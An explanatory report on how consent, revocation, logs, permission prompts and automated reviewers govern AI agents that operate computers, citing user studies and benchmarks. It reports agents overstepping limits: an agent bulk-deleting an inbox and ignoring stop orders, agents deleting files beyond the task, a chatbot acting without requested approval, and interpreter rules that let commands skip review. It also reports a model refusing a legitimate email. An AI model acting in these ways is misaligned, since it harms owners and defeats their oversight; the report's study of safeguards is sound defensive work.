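# Consent, revocation and logs as safeguards for AI agents that operate computers

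## What does it mean to govern an agent by consent, revocation and logs?

An AI agent is a system built on a language model that chooses and carries out actions through software tools to complete a task. A chatbot can draft an email, but an agent can also send it, delete the thread it answers and move the meeting it mentions. By 2026 people were running agents that execute commands, edit files, click through websites and work inside personal accounts, often on an unattended computer. The person or organisation with authority over that machine or account is its owner. In *Securing Computer-Use Agents*, a survey of such systems, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) note that a mistake in conversation usually remains text, while the same mistake in live software can delete a file, leak a secret or make an unintended transfer.

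Under the usual safeguards, the owner consents to what the agent may do, can revoke that consent, and can read a log of what the agent did. These safeguards put the owner in charge, but they depend on the owner to understand a request before agreeing to it, read the log, and step in. An owner who is asleep or on a train does these things late or not at all.

### How a model's output becomes an action

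A language model cannot read or change a file by itself. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, explains in its developer documentation, *How tool use works*, how a model acts through other software. A developer gives the model a list of tools, each with a name and a description of its inputs. To use a tool, the model outputs a structured request with the tool's name and arguments, such as a command-running tool and the text of the command. Each action requested this way is a tool call. Ordinary software around the model runs the operation and adds the result to the conversation. The model may then make another request, and the loop continues until it gives a final answer or stops for some other reason. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, a guide to the company's command-line agent, calls the surrounding software a "harness".

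A safeguard can act between the agent's request and the action. With a permission prompt, the harness holds the request, shows it to the owner and runs it only if the owner agrees. With a standing permission, the owner sets a rule that allows a whole class of requests without asking again. The owner can't always intervene before the action, however, because some tools, including web search and code execution, run on Anthropic's servers, and the developer's application typically receives the request and the result together after the tool has run. For those tools, consent amounts to having switched the tool on.

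A permission also differs from an instruction, although the two can look alike to the user. Chen and colleagues write an agent as a policy π(a_t | h_t, o_t, g, c), in which the action a_t at step t depends on the agent's internal state h_t, what it can observe o_t, the user's goal g and a set of constraints c. An instruction such as "Leave the photos alone" is part of c. It makes some actions less likely, but nothing outside the model enforces it. A permission rule in the harness applies later, to a_t itself, regardless of what produced it. The difference grows with the length of the task. Claude Code condenses a long conversation into a summary as it nears the model's input limit, and Anthropic warns that detailed early instructions may get lost in the process. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, a rule that denies a command blocks it in every mode.

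The account an agent runs under and the credentials it can use (the passwords, keys and tokens that services accept as proof of authority) determine what its actions can reach. This access is usually far broader than the task requires. For example, an agent asked to tidy one folder may have rights over the whole disk. Overreach is an action that the agent is technically able to take but that goes beyond what the owner asked for. It can happen whenever the agent's rights are broader than the request.

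### Four places an agent can run

The simplest arrangement is a command-line agent on the owner's computer, with the owner at the keyboard. Claude Code, for example, starts in a folder, works on the files there and can run any command the owner could run. The owner can press the escape key to cancel the tool call in progress. The program writes every message, tool call and result to a plain-text file on the same machine, and copies each file before editing it so that the owner can restore the earlier version.

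In a second arrangement, the owner controls a home computer from a phone. With Anthropic's Remote Control feature, files and commands remain on the home computer, which has to stay switched on, and the owner can get a phone notification when a long task finishes or needs a decision. OpenClaw, an open-source agent released in November 2025, works in a similar way. Krebs on Security (2026), a computer-security news site, describes it as running locally, connecting to chat apps such as WhatsApp and Signal, and acting without waiting for a prompt.

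The agent can also work on a rented machine in the cloud, where it keeps running after the owner closes the laptop. A saved configuration controls the machine's network access, as Anthropic's *Claude Code on the web* explains, and the owner separately grants access to code on GitHub. The phone app offers a mode in which the agent asks before editing files or running commands, but only for sessions on the owner's home machine, not in the cloud.

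Finally, the vendor can host a browser and let the agent use it. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* describes a browser in which tasks continue in the background after the owner leaves the conversation, and pause when the agent needs information or a confirmation. MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work’s New Cloud Browser Feature* notes that the work continues even when the owner's computer is off. At launch this browser could not sign in to websites, but by August 2026 it could. Notebookcheck, a technology news site, reported that the owner types the password into a form when the agent reaches a login page. The browser then keeps cookies and signed-in sessions, separate from those on the owner's device, until the owner clears them in the settings.

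Phone-steered computers, cloud machines and hosted browsers are all remote machines: computers the agent operates while the owner is not sitting at them.

### The sequence, and what each step has to achieve

The safeguards form a sequence. The owner grants authority, the agent acts, a log records the actions, someone notices a problem, someone withdraws the authority, and someone repairs the damage. Suppose an owner who is travelling asks an agent on her home computer to free disk space by deleting old video files.

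The permission a user grants has to match what she intends to allow. *Delegation Rights* (2026), a paper on the law and economics of letting software act inside user accounts, says she should know which agent she is authorising, what data it will see, for how long, which actions it may take and which of them need separate confirmation. Permission for one task should not become a general licence, and the agent should never hold more rights than the user has. By that standard, she could properly grant permission to delete files in the video folder this afternoon, but not permission simply to run delete commands.

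While the agent acts, the harness or the operating system has to block any action outside the grant. If the agent runs with all of the owner's rights and no rule limits what it can do, the grant exists only as words in a conversation.

The log has to contain the agent's actions. *Delegation Rights* recommends that it show what the agent did, when, under what authorisation, and whether an action needed further confirmation. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* told business customers that their compliance logs would include conversations with ChatGPT agent, a hosted-browser product the company has since withdrawn, but not the agent's individual actions. The owner also needs a view of the record that an intruder cannot edit. Jamieson O'Reilly, a penetration tester quoted by Krebs on Security, found hundreds of OpenClaw control pages exposed on the internet and warned that an attacker with access to one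 could filter or alter messages before the owner saw them.

Somebody able to stop the agent must then learn that something is wrong. The detection delay is the time from the start of the harmful behaviour until that person learns of it, and a log that nobody reads does not shorten it. The revocation delay runs from the decision to withdraw authority until no further action can take effect under it. *Delegation Rights* proposes that revocation cancel active credentials and stop pending automated work, since an agent that keeps a valid key has not really lost its authority. Repair comes last, and how much it can undo is the least certain. A backup can restore a video, but *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) points out that information cannot be recalled once it has reached a recipient.

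The delays in noticing a mistake and stopping the agent add up. If an agent deletes the wrong files at ten a minute, its owner checks her phone after thirty minutes, and her order to stop takes two minutes to take effect, she has lost about 320 files, minus any she can restore from a backup. A permission prompt avoids these delays because she judges the action before it happens. It works only as long as she reads it, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of prompts. Most of those commands may well have been harmless, but one would also expect a figure like this from approval fatigue, the decline in attention that comes with answering many similar prompts.

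### What makes consent valid

The rest of the sequence depends on the grant, so the grant has to be real consent, which means it must be informed, specific, freely given and revocable. The most familiar statement of these conditions is in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law. Article 4(11) defines consent as a "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous" indication of a person's wishes, expressed by a statement or a clear affirmative action. According to *Consent under GDPR* (2026), a short guide from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), the body that brings together the EU's privacy regulators, consent that fails any one of the conditions is invalid.

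The regulation addresses organisations that process personal data. An owner's instruction to an agent differs because it authorises actions, some of which affect other people, but the regulation's tests for consent are still useful for judging it. Consent is informed only if the owner knows what the tool call will do and what it can reach. It is specific only if it names a purpose, and the guide rejects vague purposes such as "improving user experience". OpenAI similarly told users of its agent to avoid prompts like "Check my email and handle everything."

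Free choice means that people can refuse without a penalty. The guide's example is a photo-editing app that demands location data and consent to behavioural advertising before letting anyone edit a photo. An agent that will sort one folder of mail only if it gets access to the whole mailbox would raise the same problem. Silence, inactivity and pre-ticked boxes do not count as an affirmative act, which matters for how vendors choose default settings.

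Article 7(3) of the GDPR, as reproduced in Advisera's *EU GDPR Chapter 2 Article 7*, lets a person withdraw consent at any time, but withdrawal does not affect the lawfulness of what happened before it. Withdrawing consent must also be as easy as giving it. The EDPB explains that if a person consented with one click, withdrawing should be no harder. Both rules carry over to agents. Revocation applies only to future actions, so an email the agent sent under a valid permission remains sent and authorised, even if the owner regrets giving the permission. An owner who can start a task from her phone but has to reach her desk to stop it cannot withdraw permission as easily as she gave it.

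The Article 29 Working Party, the EDPB's predecessor, wrote that when consent falls short of the legal standard, the individual's control "becomes illusory".

### What owners can actually set

In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, a workshop paper from the University of Washington, Michael and Roesner (2026) reviewed 21 permission systems proposed from 2024 to 2026 and five commercial agents. They included only systems in which individual users, not just the vendor, can influence the rules. For each, they asked how the user states a policy, how the system turns that statement into an internal rule, and what enforces the rule while the agent runs.

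The proposals had three recurring aims. Twelve systems tried to reduce the user's work, often by accepting rules in plain language or predicting them from context. Eleven defined their rules formally so that a program could check them precisely. Twelve enforced the rules deterministically rather than letting a language model decide. No system achieved all three. Only six clearly let users change or withdraw a permission after setting it, and two of those allowed this only between sessions.

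For the commercial half of their study, Michael and Roesner used fresh accounts in late May and early June 2026. They tested the Claude chatbot, Claude Cowork (Anthropic's desktop agent), ChatGPT in its ordinary chat mode, ChatGPT agent, and Codex (OpenAI's desktop agent). They granted each agent access to a test Gmail account or a local folder where the product allowed it, set tasks under every available setting, then withdrew the access and tried again. They found that the products tended toward one of two extremes, either prompting the owner frequently or relying on an automated reviewer, a separate model that allows or blocks actions in the owner's place, with little explanation.

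ChatGPT's chat mode required approval for every action under a permission policy, and Michael and Roesner found no way to approve anything in advance. The Claude chatbot offered the options "Always allow", "Needs approval" and "Blocked". Yet under "Needs approval" it created an email draft without asking, and the browser's record of the call had a tag marking it as not requiring approval. The researchers reproduced this at least three times and reported it to Anthropic in July. The owner could prevent it only by blocking the tool. Codex was more transparent because its automated review was a visible setting, off by default, though it applied to every tool in a session or to none.

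Claude Cowork failed to meet Article 7(3)'s standard for withdrawing consent. A user could give it permission to read or delete files in a folder with one click, but the researchers found no way to withdraw that permission within the app. New sessions started without it, but old sessions reopened from the history still had it. Removing the permission permanently required using operating-system settings or uninstalling the program.

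The hosted browser in ChatGPT agent offered no permission settings. It opened Gmail without asking, though the chat mode would have needed approval to do so. OpenAI's help page listed confirmations for high-impact actions among the product's safeguards, so the agent may have paused at points OpenAI chose, but Michael and Roesner found no way for the owner to choose them.

These observations of two companies' products were made from the outside over a few weeks, and the products have since changed. OpenAI has replaced ChatGPT agent, and its newer cloud browser has permission levels for individual sites, with "Always ask" as the default, according to Notebookcheck. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* now describes settings that determine when ChatGPT asks before it uses an app. By contrast, Anthropic's Claude Code now starts interactive sessions in a terminal or the VS Code editor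 with automated review by default, though an owner can switch back to prompts. The gaps found in the survey may have closed, but owners still have to choose between answering many prompts and trusting a reviewer they cannot inspect.

### The case for leaving the owner in control

Owner control matters because somebody has to decide what an agent may do, and the owner often knows things that no one else does. A safeguard that overrides the owner can be wrong about what the owner wants. Michael and Roesner give the example of a vendor's rule that passport details may go only to recognised airlines. The rule is too strict for a traveller who uses a specialist booking service and too loose for one who never wants to share a passport number with anybody. Both preferences are reasonable, but no single setting suits both travellers. Michael and Roesner also asked ChatGPT to send an email whose wording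 resembled an attack. It refused, citing "OpenAI's safety checks", although they did want the email sent.

People have also long delegated work to assistants, contractors and junior colleagues in this way, without watching each keystroke. They say what they want, set limits, ask for an account afterwards, and end the arrangement if it goes badly. Anthropic tells Claude Code users to think of using it as delegating to a capable colleague. *Delegation Rights* bases its legal argument on a similar relationship, with the user as the principal on whose behalf the software acts. The comparison has limits, because a colleague who is about to delete ten thousand messages will probably hesitate, takes a while to do it, and has a reputation to lose. But it explains why permission, a record and the power to dismiss seem like the natural tools, and they do suit a good deal of work.

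That work tends to be small, visible and reversible. For example, an agent might repair a failing software test while its owner sits at the same screen. The request covers a few files, so the owner can understand what she is allowing. She sees the edits as they happen, so she can notice a mistake within seconds. Pressing Escape stops the agent, and the saved copies restore the files. Every step works here, and heavier safeguards would slow her down for little gain. Anthropic's guide acknowledges that the saved copies do not cover databases, deployments or other remote systems.

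Krebs on Security reports that in February 2026, OpenClaw began bulk-deleting the email inbox of Summer Yue, director of safety and alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, even though she had told it to confirm before acting. She sent it messages ordering it to stop, but they had no effect, and she had to run to the computer to end it.

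## Do owners know what they are approving?

Summer Yue had told OpenClaw to confirm before acting. A permission prompt enforces that instruction and would probably have worked in her case, because anyone can understand what it means to delete the emails in an inbox. Agents that work through a command line ask owners to approve actions that are much harder to judge, so a "yes" may not be informed consent.

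### The command and its effect

A prompt for a command usually shows the command's text, which can reveal little about what the command will do. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. A user asks an agent to remove the files left over from earlier builds of a program and compile it again. The agent proposes `make clean && make`, a command that many programmers type every day. The first half runs whatever instructions are listed under the name "clean" in a project file called the Makefile. In one project, those instructions delete the folder `build/`, which the second half recreates, but in another they delete `src/` and `.git/`, which hold the source code and its history. The owner would see the same prompt in both cases.

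To know what she was approving when an agent asked to run `make clean`, an owner would have to open the Makefile, find the entry for "clean", read any scripts it calls, and compare what they do with what she asked for. She may remember what is in the Makefile if she wrote it herself, but not if she downloaded the project last week. If the entry runs a compiled program, she can't simply read what it does.

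Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) analysed 290 public reports of file misuse in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* and found that uninformative approval prompts contributed to 31 of them. Their simplest example is `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever code the file contains. They also reproduce a prompt that Codex showed a user who had asked it to replace one word in one file. It contained a long line of shell script that checked whether the file existed, edited it and then searched it for both the old word and the new one. The effect was trivial, but an owner who couldn't read shell script couldn't have known that from the prompt.

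Shell commands are harder for owners to judge than requests to use other tools, because their effect depends on code and files that the prompt leaves out. A proposed file edit contains the change itself, and a request to send an email can show the recipient and the text.

An owner who sees only a command can miss the harm it will do, and being more suspicious would not solve this. Wu and colleagues built 102 tasks in which a routine command ran a tool that also deleted or overwrote a file. They paired each task with a harmless version that used the same request and command. When a language model judged the commands from the conversation alone, 17.6% of the dangerous tasks still ended in harm, and the model blocked 61.8% of the harmless versions. The researchers then ran each command in an isolated environment first and gave the model a short report of what it had done. Harm fell to 7.8%,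 and the model blocked only 1.0% of the harmless versions. Wu and colleagues conclude that approvers working from text fail "for lack of visibility, not for lack of strictness". They tested software rather than people, but a person who sees only the command lacks the same information.

An owner's knowledge of the project can help her understand what she is approving, but she may lose that knowledge as the agent does more of the work. Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) found in *(Im)Paired Programming* that people who automatically accepted a coding agent's changes understood the code less well than people who reviewed each file. Reviewing may not have caused the difference, since people who understood less to begin with may have been more willing to accept changes unread. Either way, people who skip the review are poorly placed to judge the agent's next command.

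Earlier software asked people similar questions. Early Android phones listed an app's permissions before installation, and browsers still warn about suspect websites. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, summarise research that found that Android users paid limited attention to permissions and understood them poorly, that the way a warning was presented affected how people responded, and that people paid less attention after repeated exposure (habituation). An agent's prompts are harder to answer. A phone asks about access to a protected resource, such as the camera, while a coding agent may ask about a command it has just written, and the owner has to judge what the command will do and how it fits the task.

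### A test with 1,053 people

In August 2026, Anthropic published a test of whether people notice a dangerous request among routine ones. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the purpose and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved the command, which never ran.

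Of the 1,053 testers, 143 refused, or 13.6%. Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The reviewer blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, and testers refused 6 that the reviewer allowed. The remaining counts follow by subtraction:

| | Reviewer blocked | Reviewer allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
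| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The human tester caught few commands that the software reviewer missed. If every command had needed approval from both, they would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, barely more than the reviewer did alone.

Testers also refused fewer dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts, while the reviewer's rate stayed flat. This pattern is consistent with approval fatigue. However, Anthropic doesn't report how the vendor chose when to show the dangerous prompt, so some of the drop could reflect differences between testers who had reached 50 prompts and those who had not.

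Fatigue explains only part of the result, because about 83% of testers approved the dangerous command even early in a session. They may not have read it, may not have understood it, or may have understood it and not cared. The published figures can't distinguish between these explanations, which call for different remedies. Fewer prompts would help a tired owner, but not one who can't tell what a command does.

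Who ran the test and where are bigger problems than sampling error, which is about two percentage points either way with this many people. Anthropic published the test to justify making automated review the default in Claude Code, and its announcement gives no examples of the commands. An obviously dangerous command also favours a reviewer built to block destructive actions. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an earlier Anthropic engineering post, reports a harder test on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user authorised. The reviewer missed 17% of them.

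The testers had nothing of their own to lose, so they probably refused fewer requests. In a survey by Salerno and colleagues, 82.2% of software practitioners said they were more likely to grant a permission in a controlled or isolated environment. A tester who approves a deletion in a practice project may be judging the situation correctly. But the testers knew someone was evaluating their work, which might have made them more careful than usual.

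Anthropic also has some evidence from real work, where owners did have something to lose. It examined Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, and looked for serious harm the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database. It found such harm in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with automated review. This comparison is weaker than an experiment, because users chose their own mode and might have given the agent different kinds of work. Another limitation is that a model graded the sessions.

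Simon Willison (2026), a software developer discussing the results on his blog, accepted that asking people to click "OK" every few steps would not make them safe. He pointed to the 11% of commands that the reviewer had missed, and doubted that any version of the reviewer could stop an innocent-looking instruction to download and run a malicious package.

Owners working on their own machines might refuse far more than the 13.6% of dangerous commands that the testers refused. But even if they refused three times as often, they would still approve more than half.

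### Why people reject plans but not commands

Claude Code users approve 97% of prompts according to Anthropic's August announcement, and 93% according to its earlier engineering post. These rates alone are little evidence of how much attention users pay. If one request in a hundred deserved a refusal, an owner who caught every bad request would still approve 99%. The rates are worrying mainly in combination with the experiment, in which most people approved a request they should have refused.

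According to the announcement, users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval before it starts work, but only 3% of individual permission requests. So users of the same product can give considered answers, at least when they are asked to approve a plan rather than a single action.

A plan describes in ordinary language what the agent would do, so the owner can compare it with what she wants without knowing how each command works. It also usually comes before the work begins, when changing direction is easy. A permission prompt interrupts work already under way, and refusing it may leave the task unfinished. These differences could explain much of the gap, but the 39% doesn't measure how well people detect danger. Someone may reject a plan because it is clumsy, or because reading it made her realise she wants something else.

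There is some evidence that wording matters. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people without software backgrounds saw plain descriptions of an agent's everyday actions, and those who decided on every action blocked 59.6% of the overreach. This figure can't be compared directly with Anthropic's 13.6%, because the tasks and participants differed too much. Still, it is easier to decide whether an assistant should buy a $25 airport lounge pass than whether to allow a line of shell script.

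Wang, Li and Tian (2026) argue in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* that people have to remain part of these decisions because the written request rarely contains everything the owner wants. For example, whether an agent may safely delete all the temporary files in a project depends on how its owner uses them. A better model can't supply that information unless someone has provided it. This is a good reason to ask the owner about her purposes, but a much weaker reason to ask her about the effects of a command, which software can often observe more reliably than she can guess.

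Wang and colleagues also cite the number of companies that have converged on human control as evidence that it works. They found some form of approval during a task in 15 of the 21 agent systems they examined as of April 2026. But vendors may choose prompts because they are easy to build or move responsibility to the user. Wang and colleagues themselves describe users as turning into "OK-button machines", and in August Anthropic changed the default for most of its individual and team plans.

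Anthropic's August announcement still recommends that people check high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, and its earlier post concedes that automated review is "arguably a regression" for anyone who examines every action carefully. This is consistent with the experiment if such reviews are rare and the reviewer has time to investigate, because an engineer inspecting one database change before it goes live is doing a very different task from a tester who has already answered fifty prompts.

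However, approving a plan doesn't determine what its steps will do. An owner would be right to approve the plan "Remove the old build files and compile again" in both of the projects that Wu and colleagues describe, but in one of them she would lose her source code.

### What practitioners notice and what they miss

Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 about how they handle permission requests. They then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. Respondents could choose more than one answer, and some said they look at only one part of the request, such as the named file (31.8%) or the command or title (25.2%).

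In the survey, 76.6% of practitioners said they look more closely when an agent asks to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6% when a request is unexpected. Nearly all were more willing to grant read-only access, and 56.1% would never grant administrator rights. Two-thirds were less likely to approve a request that didn't fit the task.

These habits are sensible for someone who has no time to investigate every request, but they depend on the request showing what kind of action it is. Nothing in `make clean && make` refers to the source folder or to special privileges, and the command fits the task exactly. An owner who follows all of these habits could still approve it in the project where it deletes her code.

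Many practitioners also seem to overestimate how much they understand. In the survey, 73.0% said they fully understood how agents behave, yet 62.6% had doubted whether an agent was doing what it claimed. One interviewee said, "I only understand the output of what it's giving me." Another couldn't see what the agent's helper processes were doing or which instructions they were following. A third had approved an action, but the agent did something different from what they expected.

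The researchers recruited volunteers through professional contacts and online communities and relied on their accounts without observing them at work. People are likely to remember themselves as more careful than they were. That may partly explain why almost half report reading carefully when so few of Anthropic's testers refused the dangerous command, although the two groups also differed in other ways.

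A refusal can be unclear too. One interviewee, who was debugging a program with Codex, turned down several requests. The agent eventually stopped asking and continued another way, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether the new approach respected the earlier refusals. Looking for an alternative is often the right response to "no". An owner who refuses to let an agent read a password file may be happy for it to finish the job without the password. She may also mean that it should not attempt anything requiring the password, but a "Deny" button doesn't let her say which she means. Salerno and colleagues recommend that tools let users choose between refusing one action and ruling out the whole approach.

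The warning about repeated approvals is more important for owners who want to be asked less often. A third of respondents said they had grown less careful with permission requests over time. One interviewee worried about the requests at first but "stopped caring" after seeing many similar ones. Another often approves them without much thought when rushing to deliver something, and a third interviewee complained of having to click every ten seconds. An owner who has approved the same command fifty times may trust it, or she may have been tired or in a hurry. Her approval history looks the same in each case, so software that learns from it could wrongly infer that she wants the command approved.

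The Codex prompt that Zhong and colleagues reproduce made it very easy to give standing approval. When the agent requested permission to change one word in one file, the user could choose "Yes, and don't ask again for sed -i", where `sed -i` is the command that edits files in place.

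## What does a broad or lasting permission let through?

An owner who picks "don't ask again" when an agent wants to change one word with `sed -i` gives up the decision about every later use of that command. She may have good reasons, since prompts are tiresome and she can't answer them promptly when she is away from the machine. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, reports that the open-source agent OpenCode refuses every action that would need approval when it runs without a user interface. An agent running this way can do only what its owner has already allowed, so she has a reason to allow a lot.

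### How one approval becomes a rule

When an owner tells Claude Code not to ask again about a shell command, the program usually writes a rule to a settings file in the project. Anthropic's permissions documentation says the rule applies to later sessions anywhere in the same code repository, while a similar approval for file edits ends with the session. In Codex, one click can create a rule, which the program saves in a file in the user's home folder. OpenAI's *Rules*, a page of the Codex documentation, explains that an "allow" rule lets matching commands run without a prompt and outside the sandbox, an enforced limit on which files, programs and networks the agent can reach.

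How much a rule covers depends largely on where its wildcard goes. In Claude Code, `Bash(git log *)` allows only commands that display a project's history, while `Bash(git *)` allows every git command, including those that discard work or publish it. OpenCode places the wildcard automatically, using a dictionary of about 130 commands that lists how many words are needed to identify an action. For git the number is two, so choosing "always allow" for a commit creates the rule `git commit *`, which doesn't cover publishing the commit.

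Narrow rules make sense for repetitive work. An owner who has approved the same test command twenty times learns nothing from the next prompt, and a rule lets her save her attention for requests that need it. Claude Code offers to save a rule only when the prompt can show everything the rule would allow.

Even a narrow rule can allow more than it seems to. The sample prompt in Anthropic's documentation includes an option not to be asked again about `npm test *`. Like `make clean`, this command runs whatever a file in the project specifies, so an agent that can edit that file can change what the permitted command does.

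### Why permission to run Python is permission to run anything

Suppose an owner is tired of approving a script that converts data files, so she adds the rule `Bash(python:*)`. The harness now runs any command that starts with "python" without asking her or checking what the Python code does.

The agent can write a new script and run it, or put the code in the command itself after the option `-c`. For example, `python -c "import shutil; shutil.rmtree('src')"` deletes the folder `src`, and it matches the rule because it starts with "python".

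Python code can also start other programs, such as git, a file-transfer tool or a shell, through the standard `subprocess` module. The harness doesn't register these as new tool calls because they start inside a program it has already allowed. The owner meant to approve one data script, but her rule lets the agent use a shell to run any command available to her account.

Claude Code's other rules may not stop Python code from deleting files. Claude Code splits a compound command such as `npm test && rm -rf src` and checks each part separately, so permission to run the tests doesn't extend to the deletion. But it can't separate out a deletion made inside Python. A rule denying `rm`, the usual delete command, would also miss it, because these rules match the text of the command. Anthropic warns that such a rule "isn't a security boundary around the program". A sandbox would still apply if the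 owner had set one up.

The same problem affects `node`, which runs JavaScript, and tools that run another command. A rule for `devbox run *`, meant for work inside a development environment, matches any command after `run`, including `rm`. Vendors can close some of these gaps. The file-search command `find` can delete files or launch programs, but Claude Code's general rule for `find` doesn't cover those uses. Interpreters are harder to restrict this way because their purpose is to run arbitrary code.

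Anthropic's August announcement describes rules that allow interpreters as "essentially equivalent in practice" to allowing any shell command. Claude Code ignores these rules during automated review because they would let commands skip the reviewer. But the rules stay in the settings file and take effect again when the owner switches to another mode.

### How many owners grant this much

As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had manually created a rule allowing some shell commands, and Anthropic reports that the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. It also reports that 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% had rules allowing interpreters, which can run practically anything, but it doesn't make clear whether those are percentages of all active users or only of those who wrote rules. The share of active users with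 a rule that allows practically anything is 48% in the first case, which is nearly everyone who wrote a rule, and about 24% in the second.

Data from outside the company fit the lower reading better. UpGuard (2026), a security vendor, collected 18,470 Claude Code settings files from public GitHub repositories. It found rules allowing any Python command in 14.5% of them, any Node command in 14.4% and any Bash shell in 2.6%. At most 31.5% of the files therefore contain one of these rules, far below the near-universal share that the higher reading implies among people who write rules. The comparison is inconclusive because one person can have several files, UpGuard collected them earlier, and these rules don't cover every interpreter. Developers who publish a settings file meant to stay private may also be unusually careless.

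UpGuard also found permission to use `rm` with any arguments in 22.2% of the files. Only 1.1% contained any rule denying an action.

Some owners avoid prompts altogether. Claude Code's `bypassPermissions` mode skips them, and Anthropic recommends it only for isolated environments where the agent can't cause damage. In the June data, 62% of users had either used this mode or chosen "don't ask again" for a shell command, and 25% of interactive sessions started in the mode. The 62% includes both people who saved one narrow rule and people who turned off all prompts. The 25% is a share of sessions, so heavy users weigh more. Anthropic doesn't report how many of those sessions ran in isolation, where skipping prompts is much less risky.

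Lack of expertise only partly explains why users grant broad permissions. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, report that a "sizable minority" of users inside OpenAI allowed every command beginning with "python". One settings file there always allowed `codex exec --yolo`, so an agent that had to ask permission could start another Codex agent with no approval prompts and no sandbox.

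Trębacz and colleagues argue that frequent prompts create this risk because frustrated users write loose rules or switch to Codex's Full Access mode. OpenAI and Anthropic used such figures to promote automated review, so they had an interest in making prompts look bad. The explanation is still plausible, because staff at an AI company allowed Python even though they probably knew what it could do.

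### What happens when people write rules in plain language

A rule about consequences, such as "never delete anything", might protect people better than a command pattern. Yan tested this in August 2026 by having 113 people with no software background supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for its assigned tasks, and seven were overreach, such as reading bank transactions to help with a travel budget.

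One group decided on every action. For the second group, a model had already sorted the actions into those that could run automatically and those the participant had to decide on. It referred all seven overreach actions to the participant, along with three necessary ones. The third group first set rules by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information.

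| | People | Overreach prompts approved | Overreach blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of every action | 34 | 96 of 238 (40.3%) | 59.6% |
| Automated review | 44 | 142 of 308 (46.1%) | 53.9% |
| User-written rules | 35 | 133 of 199 (66.8%) | 39.6% |

After adjustment, people who wrote rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than those who approved every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1), and 14.5 points less than those with automated review (3.2 to 25.8). Only the first difference remained statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

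The rules mostly postponed the decision. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. When an overreach action came up under an "ask" rule, the participant got a prompt, just as she would have without any rule. Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead in this group, participants approved 133 at the prompt, and the other 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule.

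Choosing "ask" was reasonable, because three of the four categories covered both wanted and unwanted actions. A rule against all spending would have blocked the airport ride that the task required, while a rule allowing it would also have let the agent buy an unrequested lounge pass. Every private-data action in the simulation was overreach, so "never" would have blocked nothing that people wanted. But they didn't know that in advance, and 23 of 35 chose "ask" while only 10 chose "never".

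Postponement explains why the rules gave so little protection. They gave less than having no rules at all because participants in this group approved more of the overreach they saw. For example, 73.9% of those asked whether the assistant could read private messages said yes, compared with 35.3% in the group that decided on everything.

Selection might explain part of this gap, since anyone who had chosen "never" didn't see the prompt. It can't explain all of it, because 60.4% of the group's overreach actions went ahead even when those the rules blocked are included in the total, compared with 40.3% under action-by-action approval. People who had written rules may have felt they had already dealt with the risk, but the experiment can't show whether that was the reason.

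Some approvals may also have been sensible. Nearly everyone in all three groups let the assistant call the airport to confirm the flight. Yan counts this as overreach because it went beyond the original task, but many travellers would welcome the call even though they hadn't asked for it. The comparison between groups is still useful because all three faced the same seven actions.

The simulation lasted about 11 minutes and put no real money or messages at risk. Yan also added 19 people to the rule-writing group after the initial random assignment. Without them, the gaps were slightly larger, at 25.0 and 19.0 points. Participants reported feeling similarly in control under all three designs, so that feeling wasn't a good guide to how well they were protected.

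A real product would also have to categorize each tool. When Yan simulated "never" rules with a language model categorizing the tools, the rules let through 14% of the tools they should have blocked.

### Inside the permission but outside the task

An agent can overreach without breaking any rule. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give the example of a request to tidy a folder of five files. Two are rubbish, two belong to the project, and the fifth, `.env.old`, is the only copy of the passwords for a live system. The agent has permission to delete files in the folder. A cautious agent would remove the two rubbish files and ask about the rest, but Claude Code, using the model Sonnet 4.6, deleted all five.

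Qu and colleagues define an action as overeager if the request didn't authorise it, explicitly or implicitly, and it either changed something or read from a sensitive location. They ran four coding agents through 500 harmless tasks that gave them opportunities to take such actions. Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI, which ran with few checks, took overeager actions in 5.4% to 27.7% of runs, depending on the agent and model. OpenHands, which stops to ask before continuing, took them in 0.2% to 4.5%. The rate for the same Sonnet model ranged from 1.1% to 27.7% across the agents, so a model that rarely overreaches in one agent can do so often in a more permissive one.

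The researchers kept only scenarios in which a reckless agent would do more damage than a cautious one, so these figures don't show how often agents overreach in ordinary work. *SNARE* (2026), a related study, found overreach in 19.51% of harmless tasks across four agents and five models. Its figure has the same limitation because the study searches for scenarios likely to provoke the behaviour.

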